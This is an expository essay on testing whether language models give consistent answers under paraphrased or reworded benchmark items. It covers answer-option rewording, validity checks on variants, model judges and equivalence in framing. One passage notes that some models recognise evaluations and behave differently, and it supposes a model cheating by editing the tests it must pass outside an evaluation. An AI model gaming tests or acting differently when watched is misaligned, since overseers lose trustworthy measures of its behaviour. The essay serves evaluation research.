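Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for their small losses but don't test them against each other. The first is that models may handle loosely constrained rewording well. The second is that paraphrasing by a model may make questions easier, either because it replaces unusual phrasing with standard language or because models handle model-written text better. Other results bear on this second explanation.

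A paraphrase is not necessarily easy just because a model wrote it. Llama 3.3 70B wrote Kostić and colleagues' paraphrases and was also one of the 23 models they tested, yet it lost 9.3 points, more than the average. Similarly, GPT-5 lost the most on paraphrases written by GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company. Neither result suggests that models do better on text written by themselves or by related models.

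Standardisation could still matter when the rewriter is free to choose common words. An instruction to substitute synonyms tends to make the wording less standard, because the original often already has the usual word. In the Maslow question, for example, "Goal-setting" became the less standard "Objective-establishing".

Lunardi and colleagues' results are a better test, because GPT-4o mini could reword the questions freely and left the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, 28 of their 34 models still scored higher on the original questions than their typical range on paraphrased versions, 5 scored within that range and 1 scored below it. Standardised language therefore doesn't reliably make questions easier. These counts show the direction of the change but not its size. Each benchmark has thousands of questions, so the range is likely to be narrow, and even a small loss could place a model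 outside it.

Familiarity with the published wording may also matter. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models saw some of the older benchmarks in training and do better on the exact sentences they saw. The losses tended to be more common on older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant. Paraphrasing could therefore raise scores through clearer language and lower them through unfamiliar wording or drift in meaning, and the average would show only the net effect.

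A direct test would compare model-written and human-written paraphrases of the same new questions, after both sets passed the same comparison of claims. Romanou and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found that human-written paraphrases consistently lowered scores, but those paraphrases reworded the instructions to the model, not the questions.

The models' losses in Kostić and colleagues' study also suggest that the synonyms may have damaged the questions. The 19 models that scored at least 58% on the original MMLU all lost between 7.0 and 10.2 points, and the ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.98). Less clear questions could explain such similar losses, but so could a dependence on familiar wording that all the models share.

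Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models' scores tended to drop more on MMLU (r = 0.84) but less on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a test of clinical guidelines. The MMLU trend is partly due to the smallest models' low original scores, which had little room to fall. Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The studies also differ in that Kostić and colleagues replaced words in the answer options as well as in the question. SQuAD has no options, and they left the answer in each passage unchanged. They scored SQuAD with F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. Synonyms lowered F1 by 3.38 points and rearrangements lowered it by 2.72, a much smaller gap than on MMLU. This is consistent with rewording the options having caused part of the drop in MMLU scores, though SQuAD differs from MMLU in other ways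 too.

### Rewording the answer options

The wording of an option matters most when the model doesn't write an answer. Under *log-likelihood scoring*, a common method for models that haven't been trained to follow instructions, the evaluator calculates how probable each option's text is as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. For a question q with options a₁ to aₘ, this is the option with the highest log P(aᵢ | q), sometimes adjusted for length.

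This method rewards familiar phrasing as well as knowledge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "ônibus" and "autocarro", the Brazilian and European Portuguese words for "bus". A model trained mostly on Brazilian text may assign a higher probability to "ônibus", regardless of what it knows about buses.

To separate phrasing from knowledge, researchers trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it. The two sets should have roughly the same knowledge, apart from anything lost in translation. On MMLU, however, the 8-billion-parameter English model scored 41.2% and its Spanish counterpart 37.8%.

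Their method, ParaEval, adds up to five rewordings of every option, right and wrong, and gives each option the score of its most probable wording. The model's choice is then the option i with the highest value of

max over j of log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q),

where aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is wording j of option i. With this scoring, the English model got 42.1% and the Spanish model 41.7%, so the gap fell from 3.4 points to 0.4.

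In a second, English-only experiment, Janeiro and colleagues translated the training text into Spanish and back, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the result. On HellaSwag, the model trained on the original text scored 44.5% and the one trained on the back-translated text scored 40.1%, although both had learned from the same documents. ParaEval changed these scores to 41.5% and 42.7%, putting the back-translated model slightly ahead.

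ParaEval doesn't always raise scores, because the wrong options get better wordings too. On ARC-Easy, the 1-billion-parameter English model's score fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. Janeiro and colleagues suggest that the model had benefited from wrong options whose poor phrasing made them easy to dismiss.

Their most striking result needs more caution. When they reworded only the correct option and kept its most probable version, accuracy on ARC rose by about 8% for the smallest model and 14% for the two larger ones. (Their summary of the paper's contributions gives 5 to 8 points.) They conclude that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing. But some of this gain would occur even without any knowledge, because the correct option gets more chances to score highest. If every wording got an independent random score, a correct option with six wordings would beat three wrong options with one each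 6 times in 9, instead of 1 time in 4. The real effect is smaller, because wordings of the same option get similar scores, but it has the same direction. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12% to 13%, as expected from this effect. ParaEval largely avoids the problem by rewording all the options.

It also measures something different from an invariance test. Because it takes the best wording of each option, it estimates a model's knowledge with less influence from phrasing. It doesn't show whether the model would make the same choice under each wording.

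These rewordings can change the meaning, as any paraphrase can. Janeiro and colleagues report that models tend to choose "Streak test" over "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile". The first names a procedure and the second describes it, so they test different knowledge. The prompt also calls for a very short version of each option, which can remove the detail that made an option wrong. For example, shortening "Plants release oxygen only at night" to "Plants release oxygen" makes a false option true. The automatic checks remove duplicates and any wording that two different options share, so neither would catch this error.

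Evaluators should treat rewording the answer options as a separate family from rewording the question, with its own contract. It is safer to leave the options alone unless their wording is under study. If they do change, all of them should change in a similar way, because a single reworded option among familiar ones may be more or less likely to be chosen for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

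## Checking that each variant still asks the same question

A few faulty variants can distort a test's results. Suppose 3% of variants are *invalid*, meaning that their correct answer no longer matches the key. If each item has six variants and the errors fall at random, the chance that all six are valid is 0.97⁶, or about 83%. A model that answers every variant correctly as worded will then appear inconsistent on the other 17% of items.

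The errors damage 18% of items if no item has more than one. They may damage as few as 3% if they cluster in the same items, for example because the originals were ambiguous.

Invalid variants also produce false flips, which make up a larger share of all flips when the model is more consistent. Testing a more consistent model therefore requires a lower rate of invalid variants. Suppose 300 of 10,000 variants are invalid, and a model flips on 90% of those and 1% of the valid ones. (It might miss the other invalid ones by answering as if the question hadn't changed.) The invalid variants cause 270 flips and the valid ones cause 97, so about 74% of the observed flips are false. For a less consistent model that flips on 10% of valid variants, the figure is only 22%.

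Checking a sample and finding nothing wrong is less reassuring than it sounds. If 3% of variants are invalid, a random sample of 100 will still contain no invalid ones about 5% of the time. The table gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves open at the usual 95% level:

| Variants checked, all valid | Highest invalid rate still plausible | Items with an invalid variant at that rate, with six variants each |
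|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | 40% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% |

These limits assume that the checker never misses an error. They also apply only to the group of variants sampled, and error rates can differ greatly between families. A sample of 100 spread evenly over eight families has only 12 or 13 variants from each. If the checker finds no errors in 12 variants from a family, as many as 22% of that family's variants could still be invalid.

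### Proof and computer algebra

Sampling is unnecessary when code can check every variant, as it can for unit conversions and most renamings. For a mathematical statement in English, someone first has to turn both versions into formulas. A computer-algebra program such as SymPy can then subtract one formula from the other and test whether the result simplifies to 0, as it does for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1.

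The program may ignore exceptions that matter to the question. SymPy simplifies x/x to 1, which is right for every number except 0, where x/x is undefined. "Is x/x equal to 1 for every real number x?" therefore has a different answer from "Is 1 equal to 1?", although SymPy simplifies both sides of each equation to 1.

A deeper limitation of proofs is that they cover only the formulas, not the English. Thomas and Thomas used Lean to disprove two paraphrases from the MathCheck benchmark. For the garbled sentence about Alex's weight, Lean confirmed that 998 is not 498. For "four times older", it confirmed that 5b is not 4b when b is above zero. Neither fact was in doubt. The difficult step was deciding that the sentences meant 998 and 5b. A person made that decision, and Lean can't check whether it was right.

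Formal tools are often more useful for rejecting a variant than for approving one, because a single counterexample is enough to reject it. A short program can search small numbers for a counterexample before anyone attempts a proof.

Thomas and Thomas checked algebraic rewordings with SymPy, relied on fixed templates for some others, read a 20% sample of the surface families (F1 to F3), and had an expert read every item in F7 and F8. Errors still got through. In the connective family, GPT-4o used "exactly when" for a plain "if" despite the templates. The faulty definition of a commutative monoid was an F7 item, and it is unclear whether the expert missed it or read it only after the models had exposed it.

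Thomas and Thomas list five other benchmarks that contain variants, and say that none included a check for logical equivalence. MathCheck's check, for example, covered only fluency.

### Human readers

People can judge English directly, but they need a more precise task than "check that the meaning is the same". A good model for the instructions comes from outside the testing of answers. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied whether automatic descriptions of a language model's internal features hold across languages, and needed reliable paraphrases in English, Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased 300 English sentences and translated the results. Two native speakers of each language then compared the paraphrases with the originals, answering two yes-or-no questions:

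- *Meaning:* do both sentences make the same factual claim, so that a reader of either would understand the same thing?
- *Naturalness:* does the paraphrase read like something a native speaker could have written?

The instructions told readers not to answer "no" on meaning just because the words, their order or the style had changed. They had to answer "no" if they found any of these:

- a flipped negation
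- a change of tense or aspect that affects the meaning
- a changed number
- a changed or missing name, place, organisation or date
- a changed modality, such as "may" for "must"
- a reversed comparison
- a swapped subject and object
- any other addition, omission or weakening that alters the claim

Worked examples showed why meaning and naturalness are separate questions. For "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday", the paraphrase "On Tuesday, committee voted approval to budget" keeps the meaning but sounds unnatural. "The committee voted to reject the budget on Tuesday" sounds natural but means the opposite. A reader who gave each paraphrase a single quality mark could easily confuse these faults.

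Karne's sentences were statements. For test items, the first question could be whether the right answers would differ in any situation.

The readers corrected 12 of the 300 English paraphrases, 11 of them for errors of meaning, a rate of 3.7%. These errors occurred even though Karne had given Claude detailed instructions, including one not to turn "sometimes" into "often". The 3% in the opening calculation is therefore realistic for careful work with a recent model. The readers corrected 88 Serbian paraphrases, 74 of them for errors of meaning, so an error rate measured in English may not hold in another language.

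All these paraphrases had already passed an automatic filter. A program turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and rejected any paraphrase whose embedding had a similarity below 0.80 to that of the original. Such a filter can catch a paraphrase that changes the subject, but it is poorly suited to catching a lost "not" or a changed date, because nearly everything else in the sentence stays the same.

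### One reader or two

In each language, both readers judged the same 100 sentences and one reader judged each of the other 200. Karne accepted a correction if either reader made one. The published counts show how much the second reader added:

| Language | Corrected, with two readers | Corrected, with one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 37 of 100 | 51 of 200 (25.5%) |
| Russian | 13 of 100 | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
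| English | 1 of 100 | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |

In Serbian and Russian, two readers found at least 50% more faults than one reader. In English, two readers found fewer, but there were so few corrections that the difference could easily be chance. Not every extra correction fixed a real error, since Karne reports that the Serbian readers disagreed mainly about whether a borderline paraphrase needed a small fix.

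Agreement statistics can be misleading when nearly everything passes. The English readers agreed on all 100 shared sentences, but two people who approved everything without reading it would also have agreed on all 100. The Russian readers agreed on 89. Their Cohen's κ, a common measure in which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.21, while a statistic designed for data in which one answer dominates gave 0.87. The raw counts are more informative. Both Russian readers accepted 87 sentences, they split on 11, and both objected to 2.

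Planting errors tests the readers more directly. When Romanou and colleagues had people rate paraphrases, they included plausible but deliberately faulty ones, which made up about 5% of the sample. If a reader catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the set may still contain errors even when that reader reports none. The planted errors should be as subtle as the real ones are likely to be.

It also matters what the readers were asked, because "human-validated" is meaningful only alongside the criterion they used. *GSM-SEM* (2026) presents three "fully human-validated" sets of math word problems, whose variants deliberately change a problem's content while keeping its calculations and answer. A reader can confirm that the answer is still right without claiming that the two problems mean the same thing.

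### Models as judges

A language model can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, and several studies use one. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5, with medium reasoning, judge 100 pairs for each of four kinds of edit on each of six benchmarks. They report that 99.8% of the 2,400 pairs kept all the crucial information. In most of the 5 that GPT-5 flagged, the edit had damaged a logical phrase such as "greater than" or removed a small word such as "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities.

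The four kinds of edit were typos, deleted common words, merged words and split words. The 99.8% figure doesn't cover paraphrases or the runs of extra spaces that caused Claude Opus 4.5's largest loss.

The human figures from the same check suggest that more of the edits did damage. Three experts labelled 35 pairs for each combination, 840 in all, and agreed with one another 89.2% of the time. They can disagree about a pair only if at least one of them thinks it is damaged. Disagreement on 10.8% of the pairs therefore means that the experts marked, on average, at least 3.6% of the pairs as damaged. This minimum assumes that only one expert marked each disputed pair as damaged.

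The judge's 94.0% agreement with the experts also suggests that the 0.2% rate is too low. If the judge accepted nearly everything in the experts' sample too, the experts must have rejected most of the 6% of pairs on which they disagreed. The experts may have been too strict, or the sample may have contained planted errors, but otherwise a rate of several per cent seems more likely.

The number of errors that a judge reports depends on how many it can detect. If a judge flags a share r of the variants, catches a share s of the invalid ones and wrongly flags a share w of the valid ones, the true invalid rate is

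q = (r − w) / (s − w).

If the judge raises no false alarms, the invalid rate is r/s, where r is the share of variants it flags and s is the share of invalid variants it catches. Five flags in 2,400 variants would mean an invalid rate of 0.2% if the judge caught every invalid variant, 0.4% if it caught half, and 2% if it caught one in ten. Measuring s requires testing the judge on variants already known to be invalid.

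Romanou and colleagues instead checked paraphrases by having GPT-4o, which had written them, and three people rate their quality from 1 to 5. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o's score matched the rounded human average 83.3% of the time, but the rank correlation between them was only 0.447.

The two figures are compatible because, when nearly every paraphrase gets a 4 or a 5, a judge can often match the score without being good at telling better paraphrases from worse ones. Neither figure measures how often GPT-4o noticed a changed meaning, which an evaluator needs to know. A fluent paraphrase that has lost one condition might well get a 4. If the same model writes and judges the paraphrases, it may also approve its own errors, such as treating "exactly when" as a synonym for "if".

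### Testing the judge

Tran used a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether the two texts in each of 313 pairs produced by the perturber library had the same meaning. It accepted every pair in which only the layout, the padding or a convention such as the style of quotation marks had changed, and 74% of pairs with word-level noise. Across all the changes meant to preserve meaning, its average acceptance rate was 67%. As a negative control, Tran included changes that altered the content, such as adding hidden instructions, and the judge accepted only 15% of these on average.

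The control shows that the judge didn't approve everything, but it still let through about one in seven of the changes that added an instruction, which should be much easier to spot than a missing condition. It also rejected a third of the changes that were supposed to be harmless. Tran attributes some of these rejections to edits that look drastic but remain readable, such as swapping letters for similar-looking digits, and others to an added persona, which arguably does change the message.

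The evidence is also thin, because all 313 pairs came from six short texts. One of these, the sentence about the quick brown fox, isn't a question, so it has no answer to preserve. The judge gave three verdicts on each pair, but it ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output least random, so the three are close to one verdict repeated.

Even with repeated verdicts, the judge accepted the restructured question that begins "Why did the capital of France". Tran's table cuts off the rest, but it is hard to think of an ending that would make this a request for the city's name. Tran chose the example because it had changed by a typical amount for its family.

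A judge is likely to do better with a narrower task. The evaluator can ask it to compare the two versions claim by claim, as for paraphrase drafts, and to describe any situation in which they would differ. A person can then check that description. The judge should come from a different developer than the rewriting model. The evaluator should measure the judge's detection rate separately for each family of transformations, using the kinds of errors that family tends to produce.

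### Using the models under test to find errors

Thomas and Thomas propose a check that needs no judge. If several good models answer the original question correctly but fail on the same paraphrase, the paraphrase may be at fault. Their rule flags a paraphrase when at least six of nine models, or at least three of four, fail on it after passing the original. Testing already requires running the models, so they estimate that the check costs under $10.

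An audit of the first dataset of 50 theorems flagged 11 of the 316 rewordings (3.5%) as errors. The connective family was by far the worst. In a separate study, two people read 30 rewordings and found that 7 of the 15 from this family were wrong. Removing those 7 cut the family's failure rate from 22.2% to about 11%, so roughly half of the models' apparent weakness with connectives came from errors in the test.

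The count of 7 errors in 15 connective changes is uncertain. If the 15 were a random sample, the family's true error rate could be from about 25% to 70%. The readers' agreement was moderate (κ = 0.47), and they settled their differences by discussion. The detailed list of the 11 errors describes 5 as confirmed and 6 as borderline. Only 2 of the confirmed errors are connective changes, so if the 7 are all on that list, at least 5 of them are borderline. One of the 2 confirmed connective errors, the theorem about subsets, is wrong only under one reading.

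Thomas and Thomas say that the audit caught all 11 known errors. But they compiled the list by inspecting the models' responses, so it was unlikely to include errors that didn't show up in those responses. To avoid this problem, a second test used ten statements from university mathematics, and they wrote a correct and an incorrect paraphrase of most of them. The audit flagged all eight paraphrases whose truth value differed from the answer key and none of the ten correct ones. These results are still compatible with a detection rate as low as 69% and a false-alarm rate as high as 26%.

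They also calculate that if each of nine models has an 87.5% chance of rejecting a bad paraphrase, six or more will reject it 98.2% of the time. The calculation treats the models as independent, but models tend to make the same mistakes. The 87.5% comes from the 11 known errors, so it is probably too high for errors that are harder to notice.

### Four flags in MathCheck

The audit's most prominent result concerns MathCheck, whose paraphrases GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Thomas and Thomas ran four models on all 129 pairs of an original and a paraphrase, and the audit flagged 4 of them (3.1%). Removing the 4 moved GPT-4o from second place to last:

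| Model | Right on both forms, all 129 pairs | Right on both forms, 125 pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 95.3% (123) | 98.4% (123) |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% (122) | 95.2% (119) |
| Claude Haiku | 93.8% (121) | 96.8% (121) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.0% (120) | 96.0% (120) |

The numbers in brackets, worked out from the percentages, show that each model was one pair ahead of the next before the removal. GPT-4o had matched the answer key on three of the four flagged paraphrases, so it lost three points. The other models had failed on all four and lost nothing. A few doubtful items can therefore reorder models that are nearly tied, but this result doesn't show which of these four models is better.

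### Errors that the audit can't see

The audit flags a paraphrase only when the models' answers differ from the answer key. It can therefore miss a faulty paraphrase that has the same answer as the original, because a model that reads it correctly will still match the key. This is why it missed one incorrect paraphrase in the ten-statement test, where both the original statement and the paraphrase were false.

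Models can also hide an error by answering the intended question instead of the one written. Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 of the MathCheck pairs by hand and found four faulty paraphrases, including the ones about Alex's weight and "four times older". The audit flagged none of the four because the models had given the answers in the key. They may have guessed what the garbled sentence about Alex was supposed to mean, or recognised a well-known problem.

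The hand check found four in 40, or 10%, about three times the audit's 3.1%. With so small a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 23%, and some of the four are debatable. The hand check and the audit found entirely different pairs, so neither can replace the other, and the 3.1% isn't an estimate of how many MathCheck paraphrases are wrong.

### Hard variants that are still valid

A serious objection to using the audit to clean a test is that most models might fail on a valid paraphrase because it is hard. Deleting that paraphrase would hide the weakness the test was meant to find, and every model with that weakness would look more consistent.

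The risk of flagging a valid variant depends on how hard it is. Suppose that nine models fail independently. If each has a 10% chance of failing on a valid variant, the six-of-nine rule will almost never flag it. At 30%, the rule flags about 2.5% of valid variants, close to the rate of real errors in a careful set. At 60%, it flags about half. The true figures are likely higher because real models share weaknesses. The ten correct paraphrases that the audit did not flag restated textbook mathematics, so they provide little evidence about hard variants. On a more difficult set of 100 theorems, Thomas and Thomas found that models failed on 28% to 35% of the items in every family.

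The MathCheck flags are also inconclusive. Thomas and Thomas describe two of the four, and both descriptions allow two explanations. In one problem, the original mentions 0.5 hours a day for 7 days, and the answer is 35 (10 × 0.5 × 7). The paraphrase says 30 minutes a day, and all four models calculated 10 × 30 × 7 = 2,100. Thomas and Thomas classify this as a paraphrase that lost its units. But 30 minutes is half an hour, so if the paraphrase still gave the 10 as an hourly rate, it was valid and all four models failed to convert the units. It would be surprising for four capable models to miss such a simple conversion, which favours Thomas and Thomas's explanation, but checking it would require the full text of the paraphrase.

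In the other problem, the answer key gives 200 feet, which is how far someone is out of range. Three models answered 1,200 feet, the length of a throw, and GPT-4o answered 200. If the wordy paraphrase asks for the length of the throw, GPT-4o's answer was wrong for that wording and its original score was too high. If the paraphrase asks indirectly for the 200 feet, GPT-4o was the only model to read it correctly, and deleting the item penalised it for a correct answer. When one model in a panel of four disagrees with the other three, deleting the item can lower that model's score only if its answer matched the key.

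The audit is therefore more useful for choosing which variants to read than for deciding which to delete. Two people can compare each flagged variant with its original without seeing the models' answers. Mixing in some unflagged variants keeps them from expecting a fault. If they find a change in meaning, the variant fails its contract and the evaluator removes it for every model. If they find none, the evaluator keeps it, however many models failed on it. While the readers are undecided, the evaluator can report scores with and without the disputed variants.

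## What goes wrong when the declared equivalences are wrong

A variant can meet its contract and still give misleading results, because the contract may declare the wrong thing irrelevant. Checking individual variants won't reveal this mistake, since readers compare each variant with what the contract allows. The mistake also affects a whole family of variants at once. An invariance set can be too wide, too narrow, or right for a different test.

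### Sets that are too wide

An invariance set is too wide if it includes a transformation that changes the question. Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a health chatbot can handle short questions, and writes a rule that removes "background details". The rule turns "My son is 4 and has a headache. How much paracetamol can he have?" into "My son has a headache. How much paracetamol can he have?" A careful model gives a child's dose for the original and asks for the son's age in the short version, while a careless model gives the adult dose both times.

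If 20 of 100 items lose a detail of this kind, the careful model fails those 20 and scores 80% on invariance, while the careless model scores 100%, so the test ranks them backwards. Adding more items of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A doubtful transformation can sometimes still be used if the expected output relation is weakened. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests *reward models*, which score a language model's responses and guide its training. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Putting ten quotation marks on each side of a response doesn't change its content but makes it untidy, so a good reward model might reasonably lower its score. *reWordBench* therefore requires only that the better response still scores higher when both responses have the quotation marks.

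Even this relation is doubtful for some of their 28 transformations. One of them adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but someone comparing the two programs could reasonably mark down the one labeled bad. Wu and colleagues meant this version to be adversarial, and they also tried adding "# bad" to both programs. That is a fairer invariance test because it treats the two alike.

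### A control among the invariance tests

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* shows how a doubtful entry in the set can affect a paper's conclusions. The abstract describes all eight of its transformations as meaning-preserving:

| Transformation | What it does | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Sends the original again | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Changes the words and grammar | Yes, if the paraphrase is sound |
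| Fact reordering | Moves independent facts | Yes |
| Expansion | Adds definitions and explanation | Yes, unless an addition settles something left open |
| Contraction | Removes inessential wording | Yes, unless a needed detail goes too |
| Academic context | Presents the problem as an exam or textbook question | Usually |
| Business context | Presents the problem as a task at work | Usually |
| Contrastive | Adds a comparison with another scenario or a common misconception | Unclear |

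A business context can bring its own conventions. For example, 12.4 may be an acceptable textbook answer for the best number of machines to make, but a factory needs a whole number. This doesn't seem to have caused trouble in the study, because the median change in score was near zero for most models in both the academic and business contexts.

The contrastive transformation is a bigger problem. The paper's methods section describes it both as a meaning-altering control, which should change the model's answer, and as a stress test with distracting information, which should not. Suppose a problem asks how far a train travels in 2 hours at 60 kilometres per hour. If the added text changes the train's speed, a model that still answers 120 kilometres is wrong. If the added text says only that a slower train would travel less far, the answer is still 120 kilometres, and a model that changes its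 answer has been distracted.

The study scored responses by their similarity to the original solution, so a correct answer to a changed question would lose points. A response that gave 120 and added a remark about the slower train might also lose points.

The paper nevertheless bases one of its main findings on this transformation, the only one that lowered every model's average score. The drops ranged from 0.088 for Qwen3-30B to 0.449 for gpt-oss-120b, and the paper suggests a fundamental limitation in how such models reason when distractors are present. The scores alone don't show whether the models were distracted, whether they responded correctly to a changed question, or whether the drops came from a quirk of the scoring.

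The control probably affects the stability figures as well. The study counts a response as stable if its score moves by less than 0.05. The published rates match whole numbers of cases out of 152, which is 19 problems times eight transformations, one of them the control, so the rates appear to include it. If so, Qwen3-30B was stable in 121 cases and the larger Qwen3-235B in 106. The control accounts for 19 cases per model, so it could explain the whole difference of 15, but the published averages don't show whether it does.

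This matters because the paper's leading claim is that larger models are less robust than smaller ones in the same family. The other two families show the opposite on this measure. Stability rose from 50.7% to 67.1% between the smaller and larger Hermes models, and from 27.0% to 64.5% between the two gpt-oss models. (The larger Hermes model did worse on a different measure, the average size of the change in score.)

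### Sets that are too narrow

A set can consist entirely of sound transformations and still be too narrow to support a general claim that the model is robust. Wu and colleagues' results show how much a narrow set can miss. They trained a reward model in the standard way and measured how often it preferred the better response. The table gives the percentage points it lost on four kinds of item:

| Kind of item | Loss under paraphrase | Average loss under the other transformations |
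|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Harder chat | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 |

An evaluator who tested only paraphrases of the reasoning items would have reported a loss of about 5 points and missed losses more than four times as large. Paraphrase was the more damaging change for the safety items, so testing only paraphrases can either understate or overstate the losses from other families of transformations.

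In every mathematics item, the better response put its final answer in a box and the worse response put it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal this dependence on format if every paraphrase left the box in place.

Some of the most important omissions concern the model's situation rather than the wording of the request. Certain recent models can detect when a task is part of an evaluation, and this can change how they behave. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation scores changed when researchers steered the model away from recognising the test.

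Suppose an evaluator asks a model to repair a program and gives it a chance to cheat by editing the tests the program must pass. The evaluator words the request in 20 ways, and the model never cheats. If all 20 versions use the same artificial file names and conveniently exposed tests, the model may have recognised an evaluation each time. It could still cheat in ordinary work, where those signs are missing. The evaluator has shown that the model's behaviour is stable under rewording, but hasn't tested whether it stays the same outside an evaluation.

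To examine that, the evaluator has to vary the signs of testing while keeping the task the same, for instance by placing the task in a realistic project with a normal history. The evaluator should compare what the model does, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. The academic context in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* is a mild version of such a change, since it presents the problem as an exam question. But the study used science problems, and a model has little reason to behave differently on those when it is being tested.

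This addition can make the set too wide again. A model that deletes a database in a labelled practice environment but asks for confirmation on a company's live system is responding to a difference that matters. The contract should specify which behaviour should stay the same, such as reporting honestly whether the program works, and not require identical actions everywhere.

### Sets that suit a different test

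Changing "Tom" to "Fatima" in a word problem about apples doesn't affect the sum, whereas in a test of hiring bias, the name is what the evaluator is studying. The expected output relation looks the same in both, because two CVs that differ only in the name should get the same rating. But treating names as noise can hide the effect that the bias test should find.

Suppose a model rates a CV 8 out of 10 under the name Anna and 6 under the name Fatima. The arithmetic test's rule picks a name at random for each variant. If each name appears on half the originals and half the variants, both sets average 7 and the model looks stable. A bias test needs to choose the names in advance, put each on the same CV and report the difference in ratings, which here is 2 points. Even that comparison will miss the difference if the borrowed list only changes Anna to Emma.

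More generally, a transformation can preserve one property of a text and change another. *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing* (Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy, 2022) defines preservation using a function p that gives a property of a text, such as its topic or sentiment. A transformation t preserves that property if p(t(a)) = p(a) for every text a.

Researchers have tested translation and paraphrase with classifiers that predict properties such as the writer's gender or the text's sentiment. Men wrote 52% of the reviews in an Italian set, but one classifier estimated 56% from the original text and 64% from an English translation. Men wrote 50% of the reviews in a German set, and the same method estimated 49% from the original and 61% from the translation. However, translating Spanish tweets into English left the predicted sentiment almost unchanged. Translation could therefore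 be acceptable in a test of sentiment but not in a test of what a model infers about the writer.

Paraphrasing English tweets sharply reduced the number that a classifier labelled as hateful. In one case, the tool dropped the word "savage" from an insulting remark about Indians. The topic stayed the same, so the pair could be used to test topic classification, but it is unsuitable for testing content moderation because the missing word is part of what the model has to judge.

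These results depend on the classifiers, which may respond to style in ways that human readers don't. The hate-speech classifier labelled too many of the original tweets as hateful, and Bianchi and colleagues used only one paraphrasing tool. The figures are therefore better evidence that these properties can change than of how often they change.

### Disputed equivalence in framing

People can also disagree about whether two versions are equivalent after examining every word. The best-known case is a problem from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from. Some people see the options as lives saved and others see them as deaths:

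| Frame | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people will be saved | B: a 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will be |
| Deaths | C: 400 people will die | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 people will |

By subtraction, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (600 × 1/3). Yet 72% of the 152 people who saw the first frame chose A, while most people who see the frame about deaths choose D. Tversky and Kahneman later argued that this violates *description invariance*, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. An evaluator who agrees would put both frames in one orbit and count a model as inconsistent if it chose A and then D.

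Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that the subtraction works only if both numbers are exact. In ordinary English, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. On that reading, A is at least as good as the gamble's average. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, C is at least as bad as the gamble's average. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible can therefore choose A in one frame and D in the other without contradiction.

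Mandel gave participants a similar problem about 600 people in a war zone and then asked how they had read the number. Of those who answered, 64% chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Only those who chose "at least" showed a framing effect. When the options gave both numbers, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", 59% read them as exact, and the frame no longer affected their choices.

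Context can also change how people read a statement. When people learned that only 200 doses of vaccine were available, 71% read "200 will be saved" as "at most 200", and 64% read "400 will die" as "at least 400". This information made the two frames equivalent for many readers, because if at most 200 of 600 people survive, at least 400 die. An earlier experiment with the same explanation had found no framing effect.

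Researchers dispute how much of the original effect this explains. Mandel asked people how they had read the numbers after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that fitted their choice. In a more direct test, discussed on the research methods blog Data Colada, he added "exactly" to the options and predicted that the effect would disappear. Some researchers find his comparison inconclusive, and others think that the "at least" reading contributes to framing effects without fully explaining them.

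A different objection applies even when the numbers are exact. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that a speaker has to choose one frame, and the choice can be informative. Logically equivalent frames are therefore not always *information equivalent*, their term for frames where a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

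*Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a research team. People are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that impresses them and the failure rate of one that doesn't, even if their records are the same. A manager who gives more money to a team that "succeeded in 60% of its projects" than to one that "failed in 40%" may therefore be responding to evidence. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation for why people prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat". The first label suggests that beef is usually less lean than this, and the second that it is usually less fatty.

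Sher and McKenzie's argument is strongest for cases like these, where someone describes a single feature of one thing. Their entry leaves open whether the argument extends to choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, so it may not explain the disease problem.

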